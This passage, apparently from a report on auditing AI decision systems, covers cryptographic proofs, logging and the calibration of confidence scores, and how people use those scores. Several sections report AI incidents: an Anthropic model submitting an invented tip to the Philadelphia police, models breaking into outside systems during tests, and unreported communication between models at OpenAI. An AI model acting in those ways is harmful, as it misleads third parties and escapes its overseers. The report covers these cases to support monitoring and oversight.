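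Such proofs are slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) report in *zkLLM* that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes just under 15 minutes and is smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, proving 1,000 loan decisions a day would take about 250 hours of computing, or more than ten machines running around the clock. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *zkGPT* that a proof takes under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. These methods also usually prove the computation of a version of the model with rounded numbers, which may differ slightly from the version used to decide the applicant's case.

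The lender does not need to prove every decision. If the company has committed to the model and the log holds the exact inputs, it can produce a proof later for the few refusals that applicants dispute, so taking fifteen minutes per proof is acceptable. Alternatively, some chips have a protected mode in which they can certify which program they ran. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries in this mode. The auditor then has to trust the chip's maker.

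Even a perfect proof shows only that the company ran the promised model on the stated input. The proof would still be valid if that model treated applicants unfairly.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In real investigations, who had the record and whether anyone looked at it have mattered more than whether entries were altered. On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders received a tip written by Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip described a sighting of someone "matching the description" in the area, but there was no such witness. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submissions to sensitive forms like this one among four kinds of unintended action, and rates their real-world impact as minimal.

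Anthropic could explain much of the incident because it had recorded the model's instructions, the page and the text the model submitted. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. The page did not describe a suspect, so the model had invented that detail, which no one could have established from the submitted text alone.

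The police also had a record of the tip, but it gave them no reason to suspect that an AI had sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the incident from Anthropic and then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator. The police record confirmed that the tip had arrived, which Anthropic's own log could not prove to an outsider.

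According to the police statement in Hutchinson (2026), *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Detection took 72 days and reporting took another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable". (Anthropic's report gives the date of notification as 8 October, when its technical review was complete.) Anthropic had held the evidence since July, and a hash chain would not have shortened the delay, because nobody had tampered with anything.

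The log also does not establish the model's motive. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but notes that this view may change with further analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

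On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. The driver had looked away to pick up a dropped phone.

Within about three minutes of the crash, the Tesla packed sensor video and other vehicle data into one file and uploaded it to the company, according to Electrek (2025). *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which is normal for Teslas. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the server's copy as well. When investigators and the victims' lawyers asked for the data, Tesla said it did not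 have it.

The police nearly lost the remaining copy. About two months after the crash, an investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence against it. Switching on the computer can put the stored file at risk by starting automatic processes, including software updates.

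In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. Working from a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, he found within minutes data marked for deletion and the server's confirmation that it had received the file. The confirmation proved that Tesla had received the data, and it was on a device that the police had kept.

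Tesla then said the file had been on its servers all along but it had been unable to find it. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The judge did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it. Tesla's explanation is hard to reconcile with the testimony about a deletion. A log of who had opened or deleted files on the server would have helped the court decide between the two accounts.

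The data recovered after the crash showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At roughly 62 miles per hour, the speed given by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn him. The data was consistent with both arguments and did not settle the dispute, which was about what the car should have done.

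In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% liable. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts the award at $42.5 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages. Observers disagree about how much the missing data contributed. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the alleged deletion in discussing the punitive award, while the two specialists in Insurance Journal's article pointed to Tesla's marketing and safety claims. Tesla has appealed, and in July 2026 three state attorneys general asked the court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages.

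A commitment like the one for models would have prevented much of the dispute over the data. If the car had sent a hash of the file to a road safety agency just after the crash, Tesla could have kept the contents confidential but could not have doubted that the file existed. Anyone could also have checked a recovered copy against the hash. Without such a rule, outsiders depend on access to the device. Philip Koopman, one of the specialists in the Insurance Journal article, advises owners to let nobody touch the car's computer after a serious crash and to document who handles its memory card. That may no longer be enough, because the hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

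### Keeping logs and reading them

Large AI developers produce far more logs than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years. Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, and then had Claude review those. A model can read that many transcripts, but it may overlook the same problems as the model it is checking, and any cases the first scan misses go unreviewed.

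Reading a random sample works for common problems. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a serious incident, a reviewer who reads 500 has about a 5% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000. Rare events need automatic alerts on particular actions, such as submitting a form to a government website. An alert for every form submission would probably have caught the Philadelphia tip, but a model that performs tasks on random web pages may submit so many forms that staff would soon ignore the alerts.

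Anthropic's search also shows that a reviewer can miss incidents by leaving out relevant logs. In July 2026, Anthropic found three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, but it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. A fourth break-in, from January, came to light in August because Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models. A wider search then found no other case as serious.

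Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the logs. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests and who was supposed to review them. Casar also cites a case at OpenAI in which a team noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May, but nobody escalated it. Casar objects that Anthropic's assurances about its safeguards are impossible to evaluate while it withholds the logs. Publishing the logs in full could do harm, since they may contain personal data or reveal weaknesses in other organisations' systems. Giving them to an independent reviewer under a duty of confidentiality, as Anthropic agreed to do with METR, meets much of Casar's objection if the reviewer can check that none are missing.

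The lender has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its log duplicates applicants' payslips and credit reports, which thieves may try to steal and curious staff may be tempted to read. A log that nobody can edit also conflicts with an applicant's right to have data deleted. Usually, the solution is to keep personal data in a separate store and put only its hash, computed with a secret random number, in the chain. The lender can then delete the data and the random number without breaking the chain. But it can no longer show what the entry contained, so it should not delete anything while a complaint is possible.

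How long to keep the data depends on how long it takes to discover problems. Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months later. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months, the minimum period in the EU's AI Act for logs of high-risk systems, might never have found it. The lender could keep the short entries and their hashes for as long as applicants can sue, and delete bulky material, such as the web pages its agent read, after a year or two. It also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as someone complains, because routine deletion will otherwise continue during the dispute.

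## Confidence scores: how they are computed and when they are accurate

A log entry can also include the output's confidence score. An auditor can use a year of logged scores to check whether outputs with 90% confidence were right nine times in ten.

Someone first has to decide what "correct" means. The 14% in the applicant's file is an estimated risk of default. If it is accurate, 86 of every 100 such applicants would repay, but the lender refuses them all because it expects to lose more on the 14 who default than it would earn on the rest. Confidence in the refusal could mean the chance that this applicant would default or the chance that the true risk is above the 12% threshold, and the two can be very different. The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it is easier to check the language model that reads figures from applicants' documents, because a clerk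 can compare each figure with the original.

### Where the number comes from

A classifier assigns each input to a category from a fixed list. For example, a classifier that sorts uploaded files into payslips, bank statements, tax returns and letters computes a raw score, called a logit, for each type. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0 become 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%, so the classifier labels the file a payslip with 81% confidence.

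A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens at 90%, 80% and 95% give 68%. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 88% here. Both numbers depend on the wording as well as the content, because equivalent answers such as "$4,000 a month" and "4,000 dollars monthly" split the probability between them.

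In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability the model gave each letter from A to D as its next token, and scaled the four probabilities to add up to 100%. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

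Many suppliers do not reveal token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Evidence is mixed on which measure is better. Steyvers and colleagues cite a finding that stated confidence is less accurate than confidence read from token probabilities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the opposite result for models trained on human ratings of their answers.

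Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping the answers by meaning. Suppose the model reads an applicant's monthly pay ten times. Seven answers mean $4,000 in various wordings, two mean $4,800 and one means $400. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each group's share:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

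The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The method requires ten runs instead of one, plus software to judge which answers mean the same thing. It also misses consistent mistakes. If the model reads a smudged 8 as a 0 every time, the entropy is 0 even though the figure is wrong.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated by one of these methods and badly calibrated by another. A supplier that quotes a confidence score should therefore name the method. They also note that the usual measures do not distinguish doubt caused by an ambiguous input from doubt caused by a gap in the model's knowledge. Either may appear as a score of 60%, although a clearer scan of the payslip would help with the first and better training with the second.

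### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if, at every level of confidence p, a share p of its answers are correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

With a limited number of cases, researchers can't check exactly whether confidence matches accuracy, so they group answers into bins by confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each.

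Suppose the clerk checks 100 figures that the model read from documents. The model gave 60 of them 90% confidence, and 48 of those (80%) were right. It gave the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 26 (65%) were right. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

The error depends on how the answers are binned. If the clerk put all 100 answers into one bin, average confidence would be 78% and accuracy 74%. The error would fall to 0.04 because overconfidence in one group would partly cancel underconfidence in the other.

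A system that attached 74% to every answer would have an ECE of zero on these cases, but the clerk could not use its scores to find mistakes. The scores would lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If the clerk has time to recheck only 40 figures, she can use the original scores to choose the 60% group, which contains 14 errors. With a constant score, she would have to pick 40 at random and would find about ten errors.

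The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The clerk's cases form 74 × 26 = 1,924 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 672 and ties in 940, so the AUROC is (672 + 470) / 1,924, or 0.59.

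The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, so lower is better.

| Confidence attached to the 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 60 answers, 60% for 40 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.194 |
| 74% for all of them | 0 | 0.50 | 0.192 |
| 80% for 60 answers, 65% for 40 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.187 |

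The constant has a slightly better Brier score than the original, even though it is useless for telling cases apart. The last row keeps the original grouping but corrects the numbers, and it has the best score. Poor calibration can usually be fixed this way, but no adjustment of the numbers can add discrimination that the scores lack.

### Correcting the numbers

Accurate networks can be badly calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small, older image classifier with a 110-layer one. The larger network made fewer mistakes, but its calibration error was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the smaller one. Their explanation is that even after a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can improve its training score by becoming more confident.

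Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, as the temperature setting does in text generation. With T = 2, the document sorter's logits become 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and its confidence that the file is a payslip falls from 81% to 55%. The top choice stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples held out from training. Adjusting this one number cut the larger network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

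A single value of T cannot correct every pattern of error. In the clerk's example, a T of about 1.6 would lower 90% to the correct 80%, but it would also lower 60% to 56%, further from the true 65%. Histogram binning replaces the score in each bin with the accuracy observed there, which produces the last row of the table. It needs enough checked answers in every bin, but it works on any score, including the stated confidence of a rented model whose logits the lender can't see.

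### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a score. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α if new cases resemble the cases used for calibration.

For the document sorter, the lender might choose α = 10% and collect 99 files whose types a clerk has confirmed. For each file, the software computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true type. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.85. For a new file, it then lists every type with a probability of at least 15% (1 minus 0.85). A file with probabilities of 81%, 11%, 4% and 4% gets a set of one type, "payslip". A file with 50%, 30%, 12% and 8% gets two types, and someone has to look at it.

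If the new file is like the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true type. The guarantee does not depend on the classifier being well calibrated or accurate, but an inaccurate classifier produces larger sets.

The 90% is an average over all cases. If nine-tenths of the files come from salaried applicants and the rest from self-employed applicants, sets that are right 92% of the time for the first group and only 72% of the time for the second still average 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a particular file, which may be of a kind the classifier usually gets wrong. The lender can calibrate separately for each group, but it needs at least nine confirmed files per group to guarantee 90% without listing every type, and far more for a stable threshold.

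For the loan decision itself, the only outcomes are "repays" and "defaults". A set containing both is always right, but the officer learns from it only that the model could not rule out either one. Free text is harder still because it has no fixed list of possible answers.

### How well calibrated current models are

Language models are overconfident on average, but the size of the error depends heavily on the questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, while their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

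Researchers varied difficulty within a single task by asking models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true chances from life tables. On the hardest version, stated confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. People are also overconfident on hard tasks, and the simplest explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average calibration error of 0.037 on the age-at-death task, compared with 0.150 for the other models.

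ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 newer models. Some questions had answers no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Always guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the newest. These scores partly reflect accuracy, since a model that is right more often has less to be wrong about.

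Models have been less well calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. When it first appeared, models answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly, with calibration errors above 80 points. On the current leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top model has 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39, while the runner-up has 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20. Claude Opus 4.6, which was well calibrated on the 200 questions, had a calibration error of 46 on this benchmark in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*.

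Part of that error comes from the benchmark. Its organisers accepted only questions that leading models of the time failed, which favours questions that models answer wrongly but with high confidence. According to the encyclopedia entry, an outside estimate also suggests that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions may be wrong. A model that confidently gave the right answer to one of those questions would be marked wrong and count as overconfident. But neither problem explains why two models with similar accuracy differ so much.

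A model's forecasts of its own success can be far off and still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance for each. The model then tried to resolve them. After the team removed flawed and already solved entries, 87 remained. The average forecast was 61.7%, but the model resolved nine, or 10.3%.

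| Forecast chance of success | Conjectures | Resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The AUROC was 0.71. A mathematician who attempted only the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more would have found four of the nine solutions with a fifth of the effort. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks problems it rates as solvable will pick many that are harder than it estimated.

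A lender can't look up the calibration of the model it rents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Even if a developer published a figure measured on exam questions, it might not hold for payslips. The lender can test the model on its own documents, but the test has to be fairly large. If the model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, chance alone can shift the observed accuracy by about six percentage points either way.

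### Why models guess with confidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much of the overconfidence to how developers grade models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each answer looked certain, but repeated sampling would have exposed the guessing.

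Training on human ratings adds to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so the training rewards models for sounding sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage, but their calibration worsens during it, even when their accuracy improves. Models also express more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

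Different grading would change the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 75%. Developers can also train the stated number directly by penalising its squared error, as the Brier score does. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes earlier work that took this approach. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.25 if it states 90%, so it does best by stating the accurate number. This training works only where someone can mark the answers right or wrong.

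### Unfamiliar cases and hidden groups

The results of a calibration test hold only for cases like those tested. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison that found accuracy and calibration both get worse when new data differs from the training data. One reason is that softmax probabilities always add up to 100%. If an applicant uploads a holiday photo by mistake, the document sorter must still divide 100% among payslips, bank statements, tax returns and letters, and it may well give one of them 95%. Temperature scaling does not help, because T was fitted on ordinary documents. The lender therefore needs a separate check for unusual inputs, and a new calibration test whenever the documents or the model change.

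Confidence scores can also be well calibrated overall but wrong for particular groups. Suppose the model gives 80% confidence to 100 income figures and 80 are right. Of the 100 figures, 80 belong to salaried applicants, and 68 of those (85%) are right. The other 20 belong to self-employed applicants, and only 12 of those (60%) are right. The officer sees 80% for everyone and will trust the model too much on self-employed applicants, whose papers are the hardest to read.

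An auditor can find such gaps by computing calibration separately for each group, if the log records each person's group. This is difficult for small groups. If 12 out of 20 predictions are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

### One number for a long task

A single confidence score is least informative for an agent that takes many steps. If the agent that collects missing documents takes 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the result, it will succeed only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that standard calibration measures are poorly suited to such tasks because one failed step can ruin a run in which every other step deserved its high score. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, so multiplying the steps' probabilities may underestimate the chance of success.

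Confidence scores from the middle of a task are poor predictors of whether it will succeed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models research difficult questions online and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and every measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.60 or lower, and nine-tenths of the way through all were still below 0.70.

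The main reason is that agents change direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one abandoned line of search. One agent, looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador, started at 70% confidence, but its early scores were about searches it later gave up, and its confidence had fallen to 55% just before it found the right man.

Li and colleagues also compared stated confidence with agreement across eight runs of the same task for two models. On web research, stated confidence at the last step did better than semantic entropy, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.92 against 0.80 to 0.84. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the version of semantic entropy that counts answers did better than stated confidence.

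Other researchers compute confidence from more of the agent's run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, train a simple model on how confidence changes from step to step, and report better calibration and discrimination than earlier methods on eight benchmarks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that signals from inside the model worked best in all nine combinations of model and task it tested, while overall token probability had the worst discrimination. A lender that rents its agent cannot access those internal signals.

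Li and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than intervening halfway. That suits research, where a failed run wastes only time and money. But the document agent sends emails as it works, so an applicant's employer may already have received the wrong email by the time the confidence score becomes informative. The lender needs a person to approve steps like that before the agent takes them, whatever the score.

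## How people respond to displayed confidence

A confidence score helps a loan officer only if she follows the model more readily when the score is high than when it is low. In experiments, people usually adjust to displayed confidence, but their decisions do not always improve.

### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many in ten people who shared each fact earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, first alone and then with a model's help. They gained five cents for each right final answer and lost two for each wrong one. Half the workers also saw the model's confidence, given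 as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%, so the model was often unsure.

Workers who did not see the confidence score adopted the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it relied on the model more when confidence was above 80%, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer. Yet their final answers were no more accurate than those of workers who did not see the score. Workers alone were right in 65% of cases and the model in 75%. The researchers had expected workers using the model to beat the model alone where its confidence was low, but the workers did not.

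Zhang and colleagues suggest that the workers and the model found the same cases hard. When the model was unsure, the workers' own answers were no better. When it was confident, they mostly agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers. An invented example with the same overall accuracies shows how much this matters:

| Right answers in 100 cases | Model | Officer who finds the same cases hard | Officer who finds other cases hard |
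|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases with high model confidence | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 cases with low model confidence | 30 | 25 | 35 |
| All 100 cases, working alone | 75 | 65 | 65 |
| Best result when confidence decides whom to follow | – | 75 | 80 |

The officer who is weak on the same cases as the model can do no better than follow it every time, so the confidence score doesn't help her. Her colleague is no more accurate overall, but can reach 80 by following the model when its confidence is high and deciding alone when it is low.

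The experiment could have missed a small gain, since each of its eight versions had only nine workers. Half of the workers knew each person's marital status, which their model did not use, and this made no significant difference. But the model without marital status was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84%), so knowing it gave the workers little advantage.

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, ran a modified version of the task with 112 people. They chose cases that covered every combination of high and low confidence in people and the model, so people were often sure when the model was not. They report that showing the model's uncertainty was enough to improve performance, which fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation. They also object to treating agreement with a model as trust, because an officer who ignores the model will still often agree with it by chance,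 and one who doesn't know what to do may follow a model she distrusts.

### When confidence is misleading

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) on the puzzles where the AI's confidence was "calibrated", and by 2 points (0 to 4) on those where it was "miscalibrated".

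These figures overstate what a lender would gain by calibrating its scores. Calibration is a property of many answers, but Fregosi and colleagues judged it separately for each puzzle. They classed eight puzzles as calibrated because the advice was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They classed seven as miscalibrated because the advice was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and the other five had medium confidence. A system that is calibrated at 90% is still wrong one time in ten, and under this definition each of those errors would be miscalibrated. The experiment therefore largely compared accurate cues about whether the advice was right with misleading ones, and accurate cues would be expected to help more.

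Fregosi and colleagues also suggest that participants may have sensed the miscalibration, because they rejected correct advice more often when its confidence label was miscalibrated and rated the AI as slightly less useful. A simpler explanation is that people believed the labels. Correct advice counted as miscalibrated only when it was labelled low-confidence, which is a reason to reject it. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may also come from the puzzles.

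Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, set an AI's average confidence at 60%, 70% or 80% for different groups of participants. Participants identified which of three US cities a photo showed, with advice from the AI, which was right 70% of the time. In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice photos without learning the answers, then 30 more. In the second, another 126 people read a statement that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and got feedback on each practice photo.

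| AI's average confidence (accuracy always 70%) | Noticed the error, no help | Accuracy gain, no help | Noticed the error, warning and feedback | Accuracy gain, warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 6.5 points | 76% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | – | 11.9 points | – | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26% | 7.2 points | 74% | 8.0 points |

Without the warning and feedback, only about a quarter of people noticed that the AI was over- or underconfident. With them, about three quarters noticed, but their results hardly improved. Participants with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often (32% instead of 41% on the researchers' measure) but rejected right advice more often (80% instead of 73%). They had decided that the AI's answers were less accurate, although only its confidence was wrong. A lender that knows its model's scores are ten points too high should therefore correct the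 scores. Warning the officer may only replace one kind of mistake with another.

### Learning to correct a biased score

People can learn to correct a biased confidence score if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right, immediately learned the answer, and repeated the task until they had done it 50 times. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

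| Relation between confidence and accuracy | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Confidence too high | 55% | 87% |
| Confidence too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence means probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If c is the displayed confidence and v is the chance a person gives the AI of being right, then

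log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. After each round, both numbers shift in proportion to how surprising the result was. At the start b was about 0.6, so people read a displayed 50% as about 65%. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and people read the same 50% as about 13%. But w had risen from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3, so they still took a displayed 90% as almost certain.

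Participants found the reversed scale much harder to use. 44% of those given it never got reliably above chance, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end they were ignoring the score, as their w was close to zero.

The task was easier than real work partly because its confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of rounds correctly. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99, whereas the final confidence of the research agents in *Last Step Matters* had an average AUROC of 0.85. People learn less from each outcome when the score is less informative, so learning should take longer.

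The other is immediate feedback. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when outcomes come late or never, but did not test this. In lending, a default may come years after the decision, and the officer does not find out whether applicants she refused would have repaid. Her situation is probably closer to that of the people in the photo experiment who worked without feedback, most of whom did not notice a ten-point error.

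The lender could let her practise on old applications whose outcomes it knows. Practice need not take long, since a typical participant finished Li and Steyvers' whole experiment in about nine minutes. Ten cases are probably too few, because participants did badly in their first ten rounds. But the old cases would all be loans the lender approved, and she would have to practise again whenever the software company changed the model.

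Feedback can also make people too suspicious. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game in which participants saw 60 invented questions with an AI's answers and confidence. They bet up to ten cents on whether each answer was right, then saw the result. For one group, five answers after the tenth question were wrong despite high confidence, and the other 55 followed the normal pattern. This group bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in a group that saw no such errors, and correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time instead of 89%. After the errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Five right answers with low confidence reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents.

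A single confident error had no clear effect on the size of bets. After nine confident errors, participants judged 72% of answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% after that, compared with 92% in the group without errors. Their caution was reasonable, because they could not know that the AI had returned to normal. An officer whose model performed badly for a week because of a faulty software update would face the same uncertainty, so the lender should tell her what went wrong and when it was fixed.

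### Words and sets instead of numbers

Language models often express uncertainty in words, or not at all. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The ordinary explanations did not convey the models' uncertainty, and people who read them did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60.

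In a second experiment, each of the models' answers included the phrase "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one, and some with none. "Not sure" lowered people's confidence in the answer, as it should. Longer explanations raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

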